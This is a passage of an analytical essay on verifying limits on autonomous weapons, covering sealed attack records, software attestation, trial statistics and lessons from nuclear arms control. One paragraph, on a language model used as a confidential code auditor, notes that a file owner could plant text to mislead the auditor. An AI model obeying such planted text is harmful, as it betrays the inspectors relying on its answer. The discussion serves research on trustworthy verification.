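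Miotto, a security researcher, uses a more demanding model, the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Under the 2011 version, the OSCE's 57 participating states, including the United States and Russia, exchange information every year about their forces, major weapons and defence plans. They announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead and invite observers to the biggest. They demonstrate new types of major weapons to one another, accept a limited number of inspections, and must answer within 48 hours if another state asks about unusual military activity.

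Each of these steps could have an equivalent for the drone. The yearly exchange could list which weapons can select and attack targets by themselves, what classes of target they may attack, and which units have them. The owner could announce large trials and also demonstrate the drone when it enters service. If a neighbour noticed a swarm near the border, it could ask what it was doing there and expect an answer within two days. The demonstration would be the most sensitive part, but the owner could choose the terrain and the targets, as states already do when they show a new tank.

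The Vienna Document's record suggests some caution. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops gathering near its borders. Russia did not answer, and invaded later that month. The refusal was itself a warning, but by then not a surprising one. The document also relies on counts of soldiers and equipment, such as tanks and aircraft, that observers can see. A software update would not change any number in the annual exchange, so states would have to agree to report changes in what the software may do.

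## What would a transparency requirement for autonomous weapons have to check, and can it be checked?

A transparency requirement for autonomous weapons would also have to cover drones that are supposed not to be autonomous. For example, a loitering drone might circle over a battlefield, find a vehicle and radio its picture to an operator. If, as its maker says, the drone attacks only after the operator approves, it is not an autonomous weapon system. A software change that removed the approval step would make the same aircraft one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe loitering munitions that can switch between the two modes depending on the mission.

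Anyone who wanted to rely on the maker's promise would have to check four separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What else the evidence could reveal | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone never attacks without approval | A record of each attack that nobody can alter later | Tactics, camera quality, how fast operators decide | The state keeps the records, and a treaty body keeps codes that seal them |
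| It proposes only armoured vehicles as targets | The target list, and trials with vehicles on and off the list | Which vehicles the drone overlooks | The state's weapons reviewers; observers see selected trials |
| In tests, it mistook fewer than 1 percent of other vehicles for armoured ones | All test results, including failures, and the test conditions | How to hide from the drone | The reviewers or a jointly trusted laboratory; outsiders learn only whether it passed |
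| Drones in service run the tested software | A fingerprint of the tested version, and readings from drones in the field | How many drones there are, where they are, how often the software changes | The state keeps the code, and a treaty body keeps the fingerprint |

The claim about the software in service is easy to overlook, but the test results are worth little without it.

### Declarations, open and sealed

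The easiest method is to ask states to describe their weapons. States that exchange military information in Europe already provide photographs of their tanks and other major weapons. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) suggests doing the same for remotely controlled weapons and adding their size. The drone's owner could also declare the approval step, the permitted types of target and the current software version. These declarations would not prove anything, but inspectors would know what to test, and a false statement would be easier to expose later.

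AI companies' public statements suggest that a declaration alone may be worth little. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims by 12 developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent of them from what the developers had released. Defence ministries would probably release less than these companies did.

Cryptography allows a state to make a declaration now and reveal it later. The state would use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A state could list every drone with its unit, location and software version, then hand over only a hash of each entry. If inspectors later asked about ten entries of their choice, the state would reveal those ten, and the inspectors could use the hashes to check whether it had rewritten them. The state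 would also need to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could guess likely entries and see which produced the right hash.

Richard Garwin, an American physicist, proposed the idea in 1990 for NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). It keeps a state from later changing the list it declared, but the state could still leave some drones off that list.

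### What 299 clean tests would show

To check the error rate, observers could watch the drone fly past buses, lorries and ambulances, counting each encounter as one trial. Suppose it really mistakes 1 percent of such vehicles for armoured ones. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent trials is then 0.99ⁿ. The observers want a clean result to be unlikely, say at most 5 percent, if the drone is that bad:

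0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a mistake to support an error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the drone makes one mistake, they need 473 trials in total, and if it makes two, they need 628. Supporting an error rate below 0.1 percent would take 2,995 trials without a mistake.

The test also often fails good drones. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Its maker would do better to agree on a longer test that allows a few failures. A dishonest maker could repeat the test in private and show outsiders only the best series. After 20 attempts, a drone with a 1 percent error rate would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one error-free series, so observers need to see every trial.

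Independent trials are hard to collect, since three hundred pictures of one bus, taken on one flight, are closer to a single trial. The result also covers only conditions like those in the test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics. To support the same error rate separately in forest, desert, snow and towns, observers would need four series, or 1,196 clean trials. They would have to repeat the trials if engineers retrained the model.

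Even mistaking 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks may be too high an error rate. At that rate, a drone that flew over 2,000 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks could propose 20 civilian vehicles as targets, as many as there were tanks. The operator's approval would then be the main protection for the people in those civilian vehicles.

Trials provide much weaker evidence about whether the drone always waits for that approval, because the calculation assumes that the drone behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption is reasonable for a recognition model whose mistakes are unintended, but a hidden attack mode could stay off through any number of trials.

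It is also hard to decide who should choose the test conditions. The drone's owner may make the trial too easy to be informative, while a rival who sets the conditions can learn which weather or camouflage defeats the drone. A jointly trusted laboratory could choose the conditions and announce only whether the drone passed, but the two rivals would first have to agree on a laboratory.

### Sealed records of each attack

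In 2013, two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who support limits on military robots, proposed a way to check human approval after an attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would have a treaty body keep the seals while each state kept its own records. It would work roughly like this:

1. When the operator selects a target and approves the attack, the control station saves a record. The record includes what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
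2. The station calculates a hash of the record and stores it, together with the time, in a "glass box", a recorder whose design all parties know.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to the weapon, which has its own glass box. That box also records when the weapon fires, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work. The records stay with the state.
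5. If there is a question about an attack, the treaty body asks for the record and calculates the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record, and the times show whether the approval came before the attack.

Altmann's later version adds that the treaty body could pick attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. An attack might be suspicious because a drone reacted faster than a human could, or because a swarm split into more groups than its operators could control. The state would hand over the record once it no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months later but usually within about a year.

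The loitering drone needs a different procedure because it destroys itself when it attacks. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before impact, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. This weakens the evidence because the weapon no longer carries an independent recorder. Jamming might also interrupt the transmission, and investigators would have to decide whether the enemy or the owner caused a gap in the record.

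Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is slightly too optimistic, since each hash comes with a time, and a thief could tell from the times when and how often a state had attacked. Collecting the hashes only occasionally would make this information less useful to an enemy.

A matching hash shows that the record is the one the station sealed, but it does not prove that the record was accurate when it was sealed. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. The video of the operator's hands and the physical keys that identify the operator and commander are meant to make a false record harder to produce.

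The record could also show that an operator approved every proposal within two seconds. Whether that counts as human approval depends on the rule. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, which is much stricter than the maker's promise. Investigators could at least see from the sealed video what was on the screen and for how long. As with Maven and Habsora, they would probably learn more from this than from the technical files.

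### Fingerprints of the software

Sealed records cover past attacks, but inspectors could also check before an attack whether a drone runs the tested software. After the tests, the treaty body would store a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the program and the recognition model. Inspectors would later choose drones at random and check that their installed software has the same hash.

An altered drone could report the old hash, so something other than its ordinary software has to calculate the hash. In attestation, a secure chip does this as the software loads. The chip combines the hash with a random number that the inspectors have just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspectors check the signature and learn nothing about the code except whether it matches.

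*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation identifies a piece of code but cannot by itself show that the code has a particular property, such as waiting for approval. To show that, someone must examine the code and attach the findings to its hash. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), which describes a system for checking cloud AI services, similarly leaves it to users or outside assessors to establish that the identified software does what it should.

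The number of drones inspectors need to check depends on how many the owner has altered. In a fleet of 1,000 with 100 altered drones, a random check of 29 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the owner altered only 10, inspectors would need to check about 260 for the same chance. A small number of altered drones may make little military difference, but they would still harm the people they attacked. The calculation leaves out any drones the owner never declared.

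Rivals would also have to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study chips that could prove how their owners use them. They suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor, with the device locking itself if the processors' outputs differ. They also suggest taking apart or closely testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, these inspections would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

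Most of Aarne and Petrie's report is about data centres, and they call the extension to military drones "quite speculative". If a chip only reports on the drone's software, a state could end the reports and change the code at any moment. A chip that refuses to run unapproved software would be a stronger guarantee, but the state might replace the chip when war begins. Aarne and Petrie leave open how engineers could prevent this, and how a rival could confirm that the safeguard works without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

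### Examining the code without handing it over

Someone still has to establish that the tested version waits for approval. Under managed access, inspectors could read the relevant code at the maker's premises, on a computer with no outside connection, and take away only an agreed answer. The maker could hide the parts that recognise targets or resist jamming. But a hidden part might contain another way to trigger an attack, so inspectors can conclude less as the maker hides more. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expect states to find any attempt to do so far too intrusive.

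A computer program, rather than a person, might read the private files, since engineers can erase what the program has seen. Rowstron (2026) tested this in *Agentic Witnessing*, using a language model as the auditor. The model is meant to run inside a secure part of a processor, where it can read the files but answer only true, false, unsure or error. Another program, which never sees the files, breaks a broad question into simple ones and sends them to the auditor.

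Rowstron, of the British research agency ARIA, tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The main questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. Five answers were less favourable than expected, but they seemed correct when Rowstron looked at them. As a control, Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, and the system correctly answered no to both questions every time. The audits with the right papers took 20 to 85 minutes.

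The answers to three other questions were less reassuring: whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Although the code was the same in both rounds, 18 of the 63 answers changed. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. An inspector asking whether a drone can attack without approval would need a much more consistent answer.

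To limit leakage, Rowstron allows about 40 questions per session. Each question has four possible answers, so an answer carries at most 2 bits and a session can reveal at most about 80. This limit was calculated rather than measured. Rowstron only simulated the secure hardware and sent the material to an outside Google model for analysis, so the experiment tested the auditor's judgement much more than its secrecy.

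Eighty bits are far too few to copy a recognition model, but an enemy could learn from just one whether the drone recognises a tank under a net. The two sides would therefore have to agree on which questions to ask as well as how many. The owner could also plant text in the files to mislead the auditor. Rowstron's system would keep signed evidence of this, which might help in a commercial lawsuit but would be of little use to a country that had already relied on the answer.

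#### Proving a test score

Error rates may suit this kind of checking better, because they are numbers. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can show that a particular model produced an output, or that it reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor has chosen. The drone's owner would first give the inspectors a hash of the model. The inspectors would then choose pictures of vehicles, and the owner would run the model on them and prove its score without disclosing the model. But if the inspectors chose many pictures of one kind of camouflage, the score itself would be a military secret. It would be safer to prove only that the model met the agreed standard on a mixed set.

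This would test the model on pictures but leave out the camera, the weather and the approval step. Checking also has mathematical limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers whether a check can be both private and much faster than repeating the AI's work, and cites earlier results showing that for some computations such speed is hard to achieve even without privacy.

Some organisations have already tried private checks on AI systems. Lawfare reported that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, so that none had to show its data to the others. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) described a Google DeepMind trial that used secure computing environments to keep test questions hidden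 from the model before the test. The partners in both cases wanted the trials to succeed, so, like the six narrow tasks that Daley cites, they do not show that the approach would work against a hostile state.

### What monitoring computing power would add

Proposals for AI treaties often concentrate on the large data centres where companies train their most capable models. The owner would declare each large computing job, and devices on the network cables would record the data going in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a design for such a device. Inspectors could later choose part of a declared job and repeat it to check whether the results match the recording. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which each side supplies computers that it trusts to repeat the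 work, and the two compare results confidentially. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) think, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, that zero-knowledge proofs could eventually cover the training of the largest models too.

These checks work only at sites the inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most undeclared sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if the owner did nothing to conceal them. If the owner tried to conceal them, even sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed.

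The drone's narrow model needs only a tiny fraction of that, so monitoring large data centres would provide no evidence for any of the four claims. For targeting software, monitoring could show that a state had trained a general model, but not whether officers used the model to choose targets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that it is difficult to verify that every use of a model has a given property. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to their inspection. It also predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification soon.

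### Are partial checks enough?

The best-known objection is that software can change after the inspectors leave. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that a state could update a whole fleet far more quickly than it could build missiles or enrichment plants. It considers inspections a weak solution unless engineers find a way to monitor software continuously or fix its functions in hardware. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, while no comparable method can detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. They want AI researchers to help develop such methods, whereas Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether.

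Altmann accepts that even if an inspector could read the entire program and found nothing wrong, the owner could soon load a different version, so he proposes checking attacks instead of capabilities. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann would combine sealed records with routine inspections and each state's own intelligence. They think a state could not hide a programme large enough to threaten another country's security, and that the risk of exposure would outweigh an uncertain military benefit. Their 2013 paper argued that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing in autonomous operation, which would be difficult to conceal on a large scale.

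That seems plausible for a swarm that coordinates its own attacks, but less so for the loitering drone, which already finds and tracks vehicles by itself. Each time an operator accepts or rejects one of its proposals, the owner learns how the drone would have done alone. Ordinary, permitted use could therefore replace much of the secret testing that Gubrud and Altmann expect intelligence agencies to notice.

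Neither side believes that an inspection can guarantee how a drone will behave next month. They disagree about whether finding out later is good enough, which depends on what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to keep a rival from gaining an advantage in the first days of a war, a record that arrives months afterwards is nearly useless. It would be much more useful for establishing who was responsible for a strike on a bus, because such investigations are slow anyway. Sealed records therefore seem better suited to a rule about accountability than to a ban meant to preserve the military balance.

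For the military balance, limits on things that are visible from outside and slow to change would be more practical. CNAS suggests, for example, banning all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, but thinks it is too late, because about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. CNAS would also consider rules for observable behaviour, like those proposed for encounters at sea. Checking compliance with such rules would not require access to code, but it would not reveal who had approved an attack.

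Continuous monitoring might reduce the problem of late discovery. Uppsala University (2026) recommends it as the main form of oversight for AI, with inspections reserved for anomalies. Such monitoring is more realistic for a data centre than for a drone at the front. Altmann rejects real-time monitoring of combat because it could obstruct operations and give the enemy useful information.

How much uncertainty is acceptable is partly a political question. Altmann says that in past debates, opponents sometimes called a treaty unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. The supporters' case also has a weakness, since Altmann expects states to hand over the original records to the treaty body to show that they complied, but a state that had broken the rules would have the strongest reason to refuse. Altmann also leaves open whether states would later show the records to their own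 publics or the rest of the world.

States could try sealed records before agreeing on any treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes for countries that volunteer, and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. Researchers would first need to test the glass boxes in simulations and systematically study how someone might cheat. The extra equipment would be cheap compared with the weapons, and armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. They might find the seals useful even if no rival asked to see a record, because their own investigators could be sure that nobody had changed the video after a mistaken strike.

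## What does the history of nuclear technology show about openness and joint control?

Nuclear rivals tried out checks before they had a treaty, as AI rivals could with sealed records. Governments have tried many degrees of openness about nuclear technology since 1946. Joint ownership by rivals never got beyond a proposal, but several narrower arrangements worked for decades. They relied on physical facts about uranium and explosions, and only some of those facts have an equivalent in AI.

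### An authority that would do the dangerous work itself

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its State Department asked five consultants how the world could control the technology. They included three company executives and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. The report rejected the obvious plan of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban.

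In its opening chapter, which Atomic Archive reproduces, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspection would be difficult. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual employees and would see industrial secrets. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were checking.

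The consultants proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, with staff from many countries. It would own the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries could still operate small research reactors under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own.

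Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge in stages, ending with how to build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first stage might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway. They wrote that once the plan was in full operation, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy" (quoted in Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

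The plan had technical flaws that its critics in 1946 could not easily have seen. It assumed that uranium was scarce, but by the 1950s geologists had found far more of it. It also relied on "denaturing" bomb material so that countries could safely use it in reactors, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* is not technically possible. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. A joint body for AI would have to redraw that line much more often.

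Banning all AI work outside a joint body would be attractive because inspectors would not have to guess at intentions. States could try to reserve the largest training runs for that body, but companies already use the data centres needed for such runs to serve huge numbers of customers. A small model that recognises vehicles has no equivalent of a uranium mine for inspectors to watch. The balance between partners would also differ from the nuclear case, because each could keep a copy of a shared model. None would gain by seizing it, but each could improve its copy in secret.

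### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. In his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

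The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. An early survey of uranium would have exposed Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the secret of its scientists' progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The same criticism applies to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which also started with raw materials and left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

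Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. OSTI's *international control* recounts that they would consider how to ensure compliance only afterwards. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Inspections might also have shown an attacker where to strike the Soviet programme, and the Soviet government expected Americans to dominate any international agency.

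Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check the Soviet Union, so Washington rejected it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto, which Baruch treated as the main issue, probably mattered little in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war.

Stalin's papers show that the Soviet position later softened, at least in public. The Americans had been attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin in November 1946 to approve a call for special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. In December the UN's atomic commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked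 the plan.

#### Who was to blame

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) considers the American offer serious and stresses that the Soviet Union was already racing to build its own bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) blames both Stalin, for refusing to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, and Truman and Baruch, for refusing to compromise. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American ones.

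Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked like a threat to the Soviet state, an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

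On this evidence, a fairer plan would probably have failed too, at least while Stalin ruled. Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the original plan failed, but he still criticised American politicians for advocating openness while keeping their own secrets.

American overconfidence also weakened support for a deal. In 1944 two senior science advisers had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium to do so. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American military planners. A government that believes it has a long lead in weapons AI would likewise see little reason to share anything. It could easily be wrong about that lead, because its rival also keeps secrets.

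### Rivals who tested the instruments together

Later negotiators asked for much less than joint ownership. In 1963, American-Soviet talks on a full nuclear test ban stalled partly over whether to allow seven inspections a year or three. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake.

As Daley recounts, opponents of a ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was true, but supporters replied that digging the cavity would be difficult and would leave other traces. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors.

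In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. Although there was no comprehensive test ban to verify, they spent the next two decades working out how countries could pool their seismic data and running trials of the system. Their ideas became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it, but its network of about 300 sensor stations operates anyway and has detected every North Korean nuclear test.

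The two superpowers went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They had agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but had not ratified the treaty, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to bury a cable close to the bomb and calculate the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred seismometers farther away. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan, with both teams using both methods. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed rules, which let the host block signals that could reveal the bomb's design, and the treaty took effect.

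Relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two countries had signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles the year before, so the experiment did not create the political will for a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more generally that adversaries must be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. But joint tests can get a method ready for when governments want it.

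This precedent seems to suit weapons AI best. Two rivals could build a dummy drone with an invented target list, then let each other's engineers try to forge its sealed records or fool its attestation chip. Neither would have to reveal a real weapon. Daley recommends short, repeated rounds of testing because AI is developing too fast for experts to spend twenty years on the problem. The task is harder than seismology in one respect, because a software update, unlike a large explosion, can't be detected from another continent. The trials would therefore have to prove that equipment on the drone itself is trustworthy, and engineers would have to repeat them when the hardware changed.

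### How inspectors count uranium without taking trade secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a much weaker version of the Authority. It does not own the world's mines or run its enrichment plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples for laboratories, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has touched the material between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

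West Germany and Japan worried in the 1960s that inspectors would carry industrial secrets to foreign competitors. The standard inspection agreement therefore obliges the International Atomic Energy Agency to protect commercial secrets. A country can refuse particular inspectors and can keep sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors may study them but not take them away. At some plants, the design of the centrifuges that enrich uranium is both a trade secret and a possible route to a bomb. Inspectors there can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory analyse the dust, which shows how highly enriched the uranium is but very little about how the machines work.

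These methods were designed for sites that a country had declared, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency developed a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which allows inspections almost anywhere in countries that accept it. Baker looked at three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system of each kind. That record is impressive, though it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

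Even false declarations can help inspectors. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as filtering acid. The agency concluded that Syria had very probably tried to build a secret reactor.

Inspections still depend on the inspected country's consent. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted inspectors' access, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

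Opponents of openness can point to what happened before this system existed. From 1953 the American Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries nuclear knowledge in return for a promise not to build weapons. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received civilian help and later made bombs. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Joint ownership has survived on a small scale. Rydell's *Going for Baruch* describes how the head of the IAEA put shared control back on the agenda in 2003. Since 2019 the agency has owned a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply.

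Nuclear material accounting has no direct equivalent for AI models. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by measuring what remains in a store, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so regular counts would not reveal the copy. Advanced chips are more like uranium because factories make a limited number and can give each one a unique identifier.

### Proving that a warhead is real without looking inside

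If a treaty required states to dismantle nuclear warheads, they would need a way to prove that each warhead was real and not a dummy. Measuring its radiation would prove this, but could also reveal how to build the warhead.

One solution is an information barrier. A detector in a sealed box measures the warhead, a simple computer compares the result with an agreed standard, and inspectors see only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. But the host must be sure that the box does not store the measurements, and the inspectors must be sure that it is not rigged to show green. Two rivals would face the same problem with an attestation chip in a drone.

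In 2014 researchers at Princeton proposed a zero-knowledge method that avoids collecting the secret. As an analogy, suppose the host has two closed cups with 30 marbles in each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing that number.

1. The host prepares two closed bags with 70 marbles in each.
2. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bag.
3. They open the bags and count 100 marbles in each.

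If the second cup held only 20 marbles, the host could cheat by putting 80 in the bag meant for it. But half the time the inspector would choose the other bag, and the totals would be 110 and 90. After five rounds with newly prepared bags, a cheating host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection. An honest host's totals are always 100, so the inspector learns nothing about the 30.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The host secretly preloads the detectors with the complement of what a genuine warhead would produce, and the inspector chooses which detector measures which warhead. If the warheads match, every detector shows the same total. In 2016 the researchers made this work with small metal blocks in place of warheads, but no treaty has used it yet.

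Comparing two copies of a drone's software is easier than comparing two warheads, because a hash shows whether the copies are identical. In both cases, it is harder to establish that the first object is genuine. Inspectors could choose a warhead at random from those on missiles in service, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. For the same reason, software taken from drones at the front would be better evidence than a copy supplied for testing. Unlike a warhead, however, a drone can become a different weapon overnight if its software is changed.

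### What remains after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host country covered to hide their shape. This was a simple form of managed access, since the inspectors needed only a count and saw little else.

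Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Perkovich recounts in *No Losers* that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to its main numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington could not have sent inspectors to check.

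Each country can still use satellites to count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers. The seismic network still monitors for nuclear tests, and the IAEA still inspects countries without nuclear weapons. But satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so both governments have lost the information that was hardest to get without the other's cooperation.

Perkovich blames the decline of arms control on both new technology and domestic politics that punish compromise. He thinks states cannot verifiably limit cyber weapons and can at most agree not to attack certain targets or to follow rules of responsible behaviour. The same is probably true of much weapons AI, whose most important features are also in code. Physical violations are easier to prove. For example, the Soviet Union broke a 1972 treaty by building a large radar station in the wrong place, and later corrected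 the violation.

### Why the comparison may still help

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the verification nuclear inspectors have already managed. The argument covers only models trained on large numbers of specialised chips, with devices built into the chips to provide the evidence. Companies and armed forces would object to revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear plants, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less.

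Baker also shows that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. States could therefore begin with an incomplete system for AI and extend it when they had more reason to. They would first need chips that can prove compliance without revealing their users' secrets, and Baker does not claim that such chips already exist.

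Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons for caution in comparing AI with nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI research, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and AI is a cheaper field to enter. Additional nuclear weapons also add less and less to a state's security once it is sure it can retaliate after an attack, but nobody knows of a similar point for AI. Daley agrees that the nuclear comparison is more useful for finding methods than for explaining why rivals would accept limits.

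Baker's case is more persuasive for large general models than for weapons. One of Baker's examples is a rule that large models used in autonomous weapons must be trained to be harder to fool. Inspectors at a data centre might be able to confirm that a model had received this training, but not that a weapon was running that model.

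## What do chemistry, biology and cryptography show about openness in dual-use research?

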